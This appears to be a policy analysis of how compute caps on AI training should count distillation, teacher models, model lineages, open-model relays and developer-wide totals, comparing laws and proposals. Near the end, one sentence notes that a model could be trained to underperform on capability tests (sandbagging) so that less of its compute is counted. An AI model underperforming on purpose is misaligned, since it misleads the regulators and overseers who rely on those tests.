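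The definition of distillation left developers several ways to avoid it. It covered supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A student as large as its teacher fell outside the definition, although Lu and Liu found that a teacher of the same size can help. A student trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge arguably fell outside it too. A developer could also have argued that the definition didn't apply because its student was much weaker than the teacher, as most students are.

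The clause also covered only students of models that met the main definition. If a developer distilled a frontier model into a medium-sized one and then distilled that into a small one, the small one was not a frontier model. The act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a newcomer that had spent $20 million on a single student of someone else's model had none.

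Distillation in post-training was also a problem because the act measured compute cost by the "final training run", which could be read in two ways. If the phrase meant only the last stage of training, a student could learn from 150 billion tokens of teacher text for about $90,000 and stay far below the floor, but the same student might exceed the floor if the phrase covered all of its training.

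Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, presents the removal of the clause as one of many changes that aligned New York's definitions with California's SB 53, and mentions no objection to the clause itself. The new text counts compute from the original training run and from later modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A student model trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total. The text doesn't mention synthetic data.

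### Other ways to treat students

The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, does not discuss distillation. Its principles mostly favour leaving out the teacher's compute. It treats separately trained models as one model only if the developer has also trained them together, which ordinary distillation does not involve. But it excludes discarded branches of a model on the ground that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That reasoning supports counting the teacher's compute, because the purpose of distillation is to pass on information from the teacher.

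Pistillo and Villalobos make two proposals. The first would regulate every student of a teacher above the threshold, however little compute the student's own training used. The second would lower the threshold for students in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. Since they assume a tenfold saving, the European threshold for students would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

The table shows how these rules would apply if each were a ban above 10^25 FLOP. In the second column of results, the teacher's training, the generation of its outputs and the student's training each take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the even split that Busbridge and colleagues' formula gives. In the third column, someone spends 10^22 FLOP in total on a tiny student of the teacher from case 3. For New York's rule, all the figures are ten times higher.

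| Rule | Case 3 | Teacher below the cap | Tiny student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| European count, private data | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| European count, published data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Teacher's training included | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, first proposal | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
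| Pistillo and Villalobos, second proposal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| New York, December 2025 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The first proposal does not cover distillation from a teacher trained below the cap, which is the plan most likely to appeal to a developer starting from nothing under a ban. It does cover even tiny students. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that few organisations would be affected, because fewer than 40 had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. That figure applies to the second proposal but not to the first, which has no lower limit. They acknowledge that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow, and note that a team of six made Orca.

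The second proposal gets all three cases right, assuming a tiny student is harmless. Its tenfold factor is too large, since the measured savings in pre-training are between 1.4-fold and 2.5-fold. Those factors would put the limit for students at 4 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would still forbid both larger students. The main difficulty is deciding which models count as students. In case 3, only about 3 percent of the training tokens came from the teacher. If that is enough to lower the limit, developers need to know whether 0.3 percent is too. Epoch AI observes that AI development now relies heavily on distillation and synthetic data, so nearly every new model could fall under the lower limit, and it would be simpler to lower the cap for everyone.

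### Arguments for counting the teacher

Supporters of counting the teacher's compute can argue that much of a student's ability comes from the teacher, and that leaving out the teacher's training hides this. The experiments partly support them. At the measured savings, the student in case 3 performs as well as a model trained in the ordinary way with 1.1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the student's own training understates that figure by a factor of up to 2.5, while adding the teacher's training overstates it by a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

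Counting the teacher's compute overstates a distilled model's capability, and leaving it out understates it. Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher for just one student wastes compute, so pre-training can make the student no more capable than ordinary training with the combined compute would. A student whose combined total is below the cap is therefore very unlikely to be a way around it, but one that is only known to be below the cap on its own training may well be.

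Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher that nobody outside the company knows about. The developer trains it above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student that is below the threshold. A developer might do this without intending to evade the threshold. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, list models that companies never release among the normal costs of development.

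European law may already cover a teacher that a company uses only internally. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts some internal models, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, and a company could claim that its teacher was one of those. If the teacher's compute counted toward the student's total, the company would have to disclose the teacher or lie about it.

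Under a ban, a hidden teacher above the cap is already illegal. Counting its compute toward the student's total as well adds little deterrence, and a company that hid the teacher will not declare it when reporting the student. But it would make the student illegal too, so a company could not lawfully keep or sell the product of a hidden run. Otherwise, the counting rule matters for teachers that were legal when trained, because they were below the cap, came from countries outside the agreement, had special permission or predated the ban.

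### Objections and replies

The strictest rule, which counts the teacher's compute, would treat small, cheap models like the largest ones. In the table's third case, distillation uses only 10^22 FLOP, but adding the teacher's 3 × 10^25 brings the total to three times the cap. Companies distil their flagship models to make versions that are cheaper to run or that suit a special field such as the life sciences. The rule would forbid both, and the Frontier Model Forum does not want to discourage either.

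A minimum size would remove most of this burden, as New York's $5 million floor did. A floor in FLOP would be better than one in dollars, because $5 million buys more compute each year. But the floor has to apply to all the training of the student's weights. Otherwise a developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add the teacher's skills in a short final run, and claim that only the final run was distillation.

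A rule could also count only part of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, in proportion to the share of the student's training tokens that came from the teacher. In case 3, 3 percent of 3 × 10^25 is about 10^24, for a total of 9.5 × 10^24, just under the cap. The result looks reasonable, but token share is a poor measure of influence, because post-training uses relatively few tokens and can greatly change a model's skills. The rule would therefore count the least teacher compute for post-training, where distillation may save the most.

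Outsiders usually cannot know how much compute a teacher took. This is a serious objection to a rule that adds up exact totals, but less serious for one like New York's, which depends only on whether the teacher is above the cap. Regulators could publish a list of models above the cap for developers to check. If a teacher is below the cap, its exact figure matters, and the list would not help. The law could then accept an estimate, as the Commission's April draft did for bought datasets, or require the teacher's developer to supply the figure on request. A company that distils a rival's model without permission can hardly ask for the figure, but it knows which model it is copying and should not be allowed to count the teacher's compute as zero just because the figure is missing.

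The web already contains a great deal of AI-written text, so a model trained on recent web pages learns a little from dozens of teachers that its developer didn't choose. If the compute of every such teacher counted in full, no new model could comply with a cap. A rule should therefore count a teacher only if the developer generated, bought or deliberately collected its outputs for training. Public datasets, such as collections of chatbot conversations uploaded by other people, are a harder case. The Commission exempts them all, but when a dataset's label names the model that produced it, developers can distinguish it from other public data, and those who choose it are choosing that model as a teacher.

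These replies suggest a rule for models trained after a ban begins. If a student's own training compute exceeded a floor, its total would also include the full training compute of every teacher whose outputs the developer deliberately used, plus the compute used to generate those outputs. Case 3 and the case with the teacher below the cap would both exceed the limit, while the tiny student would be legal. The rule would sometimes forbid students that are less capable than models the cap allows, especially students of very large teachers. The developer of such a student could still legally train with the same 8 × 10^24 FLOP on data from people or from smaller teachers.

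### Teachers older than a ban

A limit on training compute cannot undo training that has already happened, but duties to document and assess a model can start after it has been trained. The AI Act, for example, gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the April draft, they would not have to retrain those models to make up for copyright steps that they could no longer take.

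If an old teacher's training compute counted in full, nobody could use Llama 3.1 405B to train a student above the floor, because the teacher alone took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the lower cap in MIRI's draft agreement, the same would be true of the 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models' weights are already on private computers, whose owners can generate text without anyone knowing, so a total prohibition would mainly bind developers willing to obey it.

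If the old training did not count, the student in case 3 would be legal at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The danger would be limited, because at the measured savings a student trained up to the cap would only match a model trained the ordinary way with 1.4 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than its teacher received. It would be a smaller, cheaper model with abilities that already existed when the ban began. Better algorithms or reinforcement learning could take the student further, but they could do the same for any other model under the cap. Exempting old teachers therefore has much the same effect as raising the cap by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5, and the drafters could offset this by setting the cap at 4 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

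The estimate is less reliable for post-training, where nobody has measured the savings well. A developer could take a legal base model and use an old teacher to add a specific dangerous skill. If anyone can download the teacher, the skill is already available, and the student's main advantages are that it runs on cheaper hardware and may lack safeguards. If the teacher is a closed model, its owner controls who can distill it, and the ban could make the owner responsible for refusing. The training limits in MIRI's draft are poorly suited to this problem. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models would not apply to a student trained from scratch, which could use up to 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could still refuse to approve distillation for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

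An exemption for old teachers also gives companies a reason to train the largest teacher they can before the ban starts. Treaties take months or years to negotiate, and in that time a company could build a teacher of 10^27 FLOP, then distil it legally for as long as the ban lasted. The cut-off should therefore be the day governments announce the negotiations, not the day the ban takes effect. Companies would have to register their existing models at the cut-off, for example by depositing a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that nobody could later pass off a new teacher as an old one. Any training an old teacher received after that date would count in full toward its students' compute.

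## Counting compute by model lineage

Lineage accounting adds the compute used to train a teacher model to its student's total. It also counts the teacher's own teachers, any models whose weights the developer reused, and the ancestors of all these models. The method needs an exact definition of an ancestor and a rule for how far back to trace.

### The family tree as a graph

Researchers draw the descent of models as a graph, with a point for each model and an arrow from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the simplest kind, a tree, in which a pre-trained model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent. Merged models have several parents, so graphs that include them take a more general form, the directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads from a model back to itself. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*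 (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face this way. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, in a family spanning five generations.

To count compute, give each point v a number c(v), the compute of that step alone, including the generation of any data made for it. The lineage total of a model m is then

L(m) = c(m) + sum of c(a) over all distinct ancestors a

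Here is an invented family, with all figures in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Model | Weights from | Learns from outputs of | Own compute | Total through weights | Total through weights and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | A | – | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | A | – | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| T | A | – | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| M | B and C, merged | T | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Model M descends from model A by three routes, but A's compute counts only once. Adding the totals of M's three parents to M's own compute would count A three times and give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, M is legal if the rule counts only the models whose weights M inherits (8 × 10^24 FLOP in total), but illegal if it also counts the models whose outputs were used in training (1.1 × 10^25 FLOP).

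Existing maps of model families trace descent only through weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it reuses another model's weights, but not if it only shares a design or code. Under that definition, the student in case 3 has no parents, and its total falls from 3.85 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The totals in cases 1, 2 and 5 stay the same because all descent in those cases is through weights.

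If a model's lineage includes the models whose outputs it was trained on, two named models can be each other's ancestors. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, which had started from V3's pre-trained weights. The loop disappears if the lineage graph tracks stages of training instead of named models, because V3's pre-training came first, then R1's training, then V3's post-training. Tracking stages also excludes from the student's lineage any training the teacher received after producing the student's data.

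### Aguirre's causal rule

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) has the fullest version of lineage accounting among plans to restrict AI. It takes a single model output and counts every digital computation that could have changed that output by giving a different result. This "compute causal graph" includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If any of the inputs came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's computations, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. If it is unclear whether a computation belongs in the graph, it is included. Since the graph is a set, a shared ancestor appears only once.

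In the examples in Aguirre's *Appendixes*, a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the original model, fine-tune it and prepare the data. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train both it and the larger model it was distilled from. Trials that people discard on their own judgement do not count. The rule therefore gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in case 5 and 3.85 × 10^25 FLOP in case 3. Each of the ten sibling models in case 4 stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the staff learned from the other nine.

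Aguirre's essay calls for a cap, initially 10^27 FLOP, on the total compute behind any output of a model, which is broader than a cap on training. If six models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, exchange text before answering, the answer has at least 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP behind it. The example cap in the appendix is narrower and applies the 10^27 figure only to training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing legal thresholds don't count the compute used to run models.

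This method is weakest where it stops tracing a model's lineage at a person's contribution. If a program picks the best of twenty trials, the other nineteen count, because a different result in any of them could have changed the choice. If an employee picks the same trial from the same scores, the other nineteen don't count, so a developer could avoid counting them by having a person make the selection. AI-written code causes the opposite problem, overcounting. If a coding assistant wrote part of the training program and no engineer changed it much, the compute used to train the assistant counts toward the new model's total. An assistant trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use up half the cap.

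Aguirre offers the definition as an example and wants a standards organisation to write the detailed rules. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter, and later cryptographically attested totals. A standard could solve both problems, but only by replacing the test of possible influence with a list of influences that count.

### Counting by project and by operation

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for laws that use cost or compute to decide which models need oversight:

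1. Count everything the developer spends on a project upstream of the final system, including data curation and the training of teachers.
2. Leave out the compute behind open resources that already existed and that the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
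6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

The sixth principle exists because developers can trade money against compute. They can pay people for data, which takes no compute, or generate it more cheaply with models, which takes a lot. The first principle is mainly meant to close what Casper and colleagues call the distillation loophole. Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which left out the cost of training R1.

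The principles count compute by project, so the total covers what one developer used rather than all the compute that shaped the model. A developer that builds its own teacher model must count the compute used to build it. A developer that buys answers from another company's model must count the compute used to generate them, estimating it if necessary, but the principles don't make clear whether the developer must also count a share of the compute used to train that model. If the teacher is an open model, the developer counts only the compute used to run it.

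Erben and colleagues assess compute one operation at a time. They call their approach "inclusionary-by-default", meaning that compute counts unless a criterion excludes it. They count only operations that directly update the final model's weights or create training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why counts by model lineage include the compute used to generate training data. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training the network on the resulting data took about 10^11. Counting only weight updates would miss over 99 percent of the compute. The search counts toward the model's total because the positions it produced suited the program's play at that stage and would have been much less useful to another model.

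The compute used by auxiliary models, which help to train another model, mostly doesn't count toward that model's total. Erben and colleagues' example is Tülu 405B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to prefer the better of two answers. Several models wrote the answers, GPT-4o graded them, and a frozen copy of Tülu calculated the probability of each one. Only the frozen copy's calculations and the update to Tülu count, at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP together, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The compute used to produce the answers and grades doesn't count, because another developer could reuse them.

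For weights, then, Erben and colleagues go back through all the generations. For outputs they go back one step at most: running a teacher can count, if its signals are specific to the student, but training a frozen teacher never does. The phrase "inclusionary-by-default" promises more than these criteria deliver. The three rules give these totals for the five cases:

| Case | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
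|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stages | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2. Merging | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 3. Distillation | 3.85 × 10^25 | 3.85 × 10^25 with the developer's own teacher, 8.5 × 10^24 with an open one | 8 × 10^24 |
| 4. Siblings, each | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 as separate projects, up to 9 × 10^25 as one | 9 × 10^24 |
| 5. Relay | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

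### Where the count should stop

The rules also differ on five kinds of compute at the edge of a family tree:

| | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Out, if a person discards them | In, if part of the project | Out |
| Discarded branches | Out, if a person discards them | In | Out |
| Reward models and judges | In | In, unless open | Training out; use in if specific to the model |
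| Open models as a starting point | In | Out, with one exception | In |
| Public text written by AI | In, unless a person changed it significantly | Out | Out |

A failed experiment that leaves behind only knowledge is not an ancestor, since neither its weights nor its outputs reach the later model. Counting it would make legality depend on luck, because if two firms had identical models, the one that needed more attempts could be breaking the law. Developers would also have to assign each experiment to one model, although a lesson about learning rates helps all of them. Spending outside the final training run can be large. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Thomson Reuters whose final run cost under $450,000. The whole development, including staff, cost about $40 million, most of it for reusable research, engineering and experiments. However, if experiments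 are not counted, a cap does not restrict case 4 when the ten siblings are ten attempts at one goal.

A discarded branch is more closely related to the final model, because it starts from the same weights as the branch that was kept and the developer used its score to choose between them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, trains twenty copies of it further with 10^24 FLOP each, and keeps the best. The total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP without the discarded copies and 2.5 × 10^25 with them. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the model's capability, since picking the best of twenty similar branches should improve it much less than training one branch twenty times as long. Counting discarded branches also penalizes developers for accidents, such as a run that fails and has to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

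If a cap left out abandoned branches, developers could train any number of branches, keep the best, and count only that one. Inspectors would also have to establish that each abandoned branch was not averaged into the final model or used to teach it. As with merging, a cap should therefore count abandoned branches. A careful developer can keep some compute in reserve for accidents.

Reward models are usually language models themselves, with their own ancestors. If a developer makes one from a copy of the model in training, the shared base already counts and the reward model adds little compute. If the judge is another company's largest model, counting its training would put almost any student over the cap, and often nobody outside that company knows how much compute the training used. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers built with 17 models, many of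 them closed and with undisclosed compute. Leaving judges out lets a strong model guide a weaker one uncounted, but a grade from one to ten conveys far less than a page of text. A cap could therefore count the compute used to run any judge and to train a reward model built for the purpose, but leave out the training of a general model that only gives scores. A judge that writes corrections for the student to learn from should count as a teacher.

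A literal causal rule fails for public text. If a web page contains a chatbot's unedited answer, the rule adds the chatbot's training compute to the total for any model trained on that page. Twenty-seven unrelated models, each trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, would fill even Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP before the new training began. Nobody can list all the models whose outputs appear in a copy of the web, either. Counting only outputs that the developer deliberately obtained, as is done for teacher models, avoids both problems.

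### Open models and case 5

In case 5, one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unconnected firm trains it for another 9 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would count only the second firm's 9 × 10^24. They exempt the first firm's compute partly because records of where open models come from are often inconsistent. The other reason is that anyone can already use such models easily, so everyone has at least the capabilities these models provide.

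The records needed to count compute by lineage are poor. By July 2026 Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories, and according to *modelDNA* (2026) the field that names a model's parent is optional, unverified and often empty. Published compute figures also have gaps. *Limite 1B* (2026), which compares the training compute of several small models, notes that its figure for one of them covers only a late stage of training and omits the earlier pre-training.

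The argument about the floor works for one step but not for a chain, because every release raises the floor. The second firm could publish its model at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third could train that model further. After ten unconnected firms had each added to the training, the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but no firm would have reported more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues foresee a simpler abuse, in which a developer releases its own half-finished model to remove it from the count. They suggest that regulators still count a developer's own recent open releases, for example those from the six months before the new model's development began. Firms with a formal agreement count as one developer. A developer could still avoid the count by waiting more than six months after each release before starting the next stage. On a cluster the size of Meta's, each stage of 9 × 10^24 FLOP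 takes about sixteen days, so the developer could complete six stages in three years and reach a total of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The main drawback would be that competitors get the weights of every stage but the last.

How much an exemption is worth depends on what further training can achieve. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that significant gains over an open model have previously required about ten times as much training, so a developer would need enough compute to build its own model anyway. Chen and colleagues achieved more with less. They trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, for three weeks on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. With a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilisation, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The original has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which is what *Limite 1B* assumes,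 it took

6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

About 16 percent more compute raised the average score in Chen and colleagues' own tests by around five points, to 78.5. Much of the gain was in legal work and safety. The average for general subjects rose by about three points at most, and coding got slightly worse. This is good evidence that a modest amount of further training can add specialised skills to an open model, but weaker evidence that it can improve general ability.

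Thomson's compute is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP if open models are exempt and about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP if its ancestor's compute is counted. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in MIRI's draft agreement, such a model would be legal only with the exemption.

A cap could exempt only open models published before a cut-off date and count the compute used to train any released later. A relay, in which each firm further trains the model published by the previous one, would then stop at the second firm. Anyone publishing a large model would have to state its lineage total, and a firm that started from a model without one would have to use a high estimate. This rule would burden people who adapt open models. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, if a company published a model with a lineage total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, anyone else could use only 10^23 FLOP to train it further.

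### Lineages that never restart

A lineage total can only rise, so a cap on it can eventually block even small safety fixes. Suppose a developer releases a model with a lineage total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP every three months. After ten updates, the model reaches a cap of 10^25 FLOP. If users then find that it gives advice on making poisons, a correction the size of Tülu's preference training would be illegal, even though it would take only 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of the cap.

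A per-model cap has the same flaw, but a developer under that cap can start again with a new model. Under lineage accounting, starting again helps only if the new model uses nothing from the old one. Suppose a developer trains three models in succession, each from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the second and third are each distilled from the one before. Their lineage totals are 4 × 10^24, 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The third model exceeds the cap, although its own training used less than half of the allowed compute.

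Exempting small updates answers most of the objection about safety. Pistillo and Villalobos's allowance of 15 percent would leave 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model at the cap, enough for 3,000 corrections of Tülu's size, or one a week for over fifty years. The allowance has to cover the whole lineage. A developer who kept teaching the model new skills would soon use it up, but a cap exists to prevent that. Erben and colleagues propose a slightly larger allowance, letting developers leave out operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the authority asks for them. A model reported at 10^25 FLOP could therefore have taken up to 1.25 × 10^25.

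Casper and colleagues would instead exempt updates based on their purpose. Their third principle covers work that only reduces risks, without making the model more capable, and the developer would have to justify each claim in an auditable report. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often improves capabilities too. Their Tülu example supports this, since preference training raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A size limit suits a cap better because it doesn't require judging motives.

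Another reply is to discount old compute. If better methods double what an operation achieves every nine months, an operation from nine months ago could count as half. A developer who trained continuously could then add about 9 × 10^24 FLOP every year without the total ever passing 10^25, and after ten years the weights would have received 9 × 10^25. The same reasoning also implies that today's operations should count for more, because they achieve more than those legislators had in mind when they set the cap. Discounting old compute under a fixed cap therefore amounts to doubling the cap every nine months.

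A rule could also count only training that makes the model more capable. That would exempt a true safety correction of any size, but it would require a test before and after every update. Thomson, for example, got better at law and slightly worse at coding, so somebody would have to decide how much of its compute to count. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can convert gains from auxiliary models into amounts of compute, even with complete records. The amount to count would also be known only after the training. And a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

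### What lineage accounting would forbid

A per-model rule already forbids cases 1 and 2. It forbids case 5 as well if it counts training by earlier owners. Most of what lineage accounting adds comes from descent through outputs:

| Model | Per-model total | Lineage total |
|---|---|---|
| The student in case 3 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 3.85 × 10^25 |
| The third of three models, each taught by the one before | 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
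| A content filter trained on examples from a model at the cap | 10^21 | Just over 10^25 |

The rule is harshest in the last row, where the model is exactly at the cap. That model could have no descendants, not even a filter that blocks dangerous requests, unless the rule exempted small student models.

A floor would not help the developer in the second row, who would still have to either train smaller models or stop using the best legal model to write data for the next one. If three generations share one cap of 10^25 FLOP, they average 3.3 × 10^24 each, and ten average 10^24. Counting only the immediate teacher would lower the third model's total to 8 × 10^24 and make it legal. But, like New York's repealed clause, it would let a developer avoid the count by distilling in two steps.

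## Counting compute by developer

Case 4 passes even the strictest lineage count, because the ten models are unrelated. Their developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, nine times the cap, without breaking it. To limit that total, a rule has to apply to the developer. Three different rules of this kind are easy to confuse:

| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on case 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for firms that spend enough on AI | Nothing directly; the firm must disclose, test or accept inspection | Allowed, with duties if the firm is large enough |
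| A yearly cap of 10^25 FLOP on all of a firm's training | The total | Forbidden within one year, allowed over nine |
| A limit on a firm's chips or FLOP/s | The speed | Allowed, but slower |

### Duties for large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, whatever models they train. They think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which answers hard questions better the longer it computes before replying, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

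Compute is also getting harder to count. Suppose a model above a threshold discovers a better network design, and its developer uses the design to train a new model below the threshold. The old model contributed to the new one, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a statute could specify how much, especially if people or smaller models helped with the discovery.

Other dangers come from the company as a whole. A developer might have a highly capable autonomous model without knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A rival state could steal a training method without stealing any model. If the law places duties on the company, it can require regular reports on everything the company trains, stores and runs, and nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to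 American banking law, which regulates many institutions by size because their products change quickly. Drug law instead regulates each product, since a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

The paper's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper also suggests counting only spending on compute, or combining a spending test with a compute test. Another variant would put duties on the whole company once it had trained a single model with 10^26 FLOP. The duties could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but the paper does not propose a limit on how much a company may train.

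The sample clause would probably not cover case 4. At Pistillo and Villalobos's price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, all ten models would cost $90 million, less than a tenth of the clause's $1 billion trigger. The trigger amount would buy about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times a cap of 10^25. Such a high trigger is not a fault in a clause meant for the five to ten American firms at the frontier, but drafters could not simply reuse that figure to support a cap.

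Spending is also harder to compare than compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, but suggests that it may be the best measure of cost because the alternatives are hard to calibrate across developers. One firm might buy chips and spread their cost over several years, while another rents the same chips and pays at once. The two could report spending on opposite sides of a $1 billion threshold in a year when they did identical work.

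Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A ban needs an answer for smaller developers, because it forbids a model no matter who trains it.

Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. It reports that the US executive branch is considering such a body. The organisation would also need a test for which developers must join.

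### California's compute and revenue tests

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

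The revenue test therefore only adds duties for developers that have already met the compute test, so a company's size alone never brings it under the act. If the figures in case 4 are multiplied by ten to match the higher threshold, the firm trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and has no duties under SB 53, even if its revenues are in the tens of billions. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger works better in this case, because the ten models would cost about $900 million in compute, and salaries and experiments would probably take the firm's spending past $1 billion.

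A revenue test can also miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. Counting affiliates' revenue helps if a rich company backs the start-up, and the law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors, according to its article *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But the act defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. That definition would usually exclude an ordinary minority investor.

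The act adds affiliates' revenues together but has no matching rule for their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and passes it to a sister company, which trains it with another 9 × 10^25. The total of 1.8 × 10^26 operations makes it a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on the model to meet the threshold, and on a literal reading neither subsidiary qualifies. A court might well decide that the parent company used all the compute. A short clause adding affiliates' compute together would remove the doubt.

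California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Counting affiliates' compute together would make both somewhat harder, since each company would need to know what its sister companies had trained.

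### A yearly cap on all of a firm's training

Neither Aguirre's plan nor MIRI's draft sets a yearly compute allowance for a whole company. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) does examine caps on the total operations a researcher or developer may use in a given period, with a budget that could reset at regular intervals. It considers these separately from caps on the hardware a researcher or developer may have.

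An allowance of 10^25 FLOP a year is less than it sounds. Spread evenly, it comes to

10^25 / (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

which is the output of about 800 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation. A cluster the size of Meta's could train all ten models of case 4 in about 160 days if nothing limited the developer's total, whereas the yearly cap would stretch the work over nine years.

Whether that delay prevents any harm depends on why the firm wants ten models. If they are separate products, each is no more capable than the cap on models was meant to allow, and the developer cap only reduces the choice of products. If they are ten attempts at one goal, the staff learn from each attempt, and the tenth model may be much more capable than its compute suggests. If those lessons double what the firm achieves with each operation, the tenth model would match one trained with 1.8 × 10^25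 FLOP using the firm's original methods. Learning from repeated runs is therefore a way around a cap, though ordinary progress in algorithms has the same effect.

The ten models might also work as a team. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A developer cap would limit how many different models the firm could train for such a team, but not how many copies of one model it could run, because copies take no extra training.

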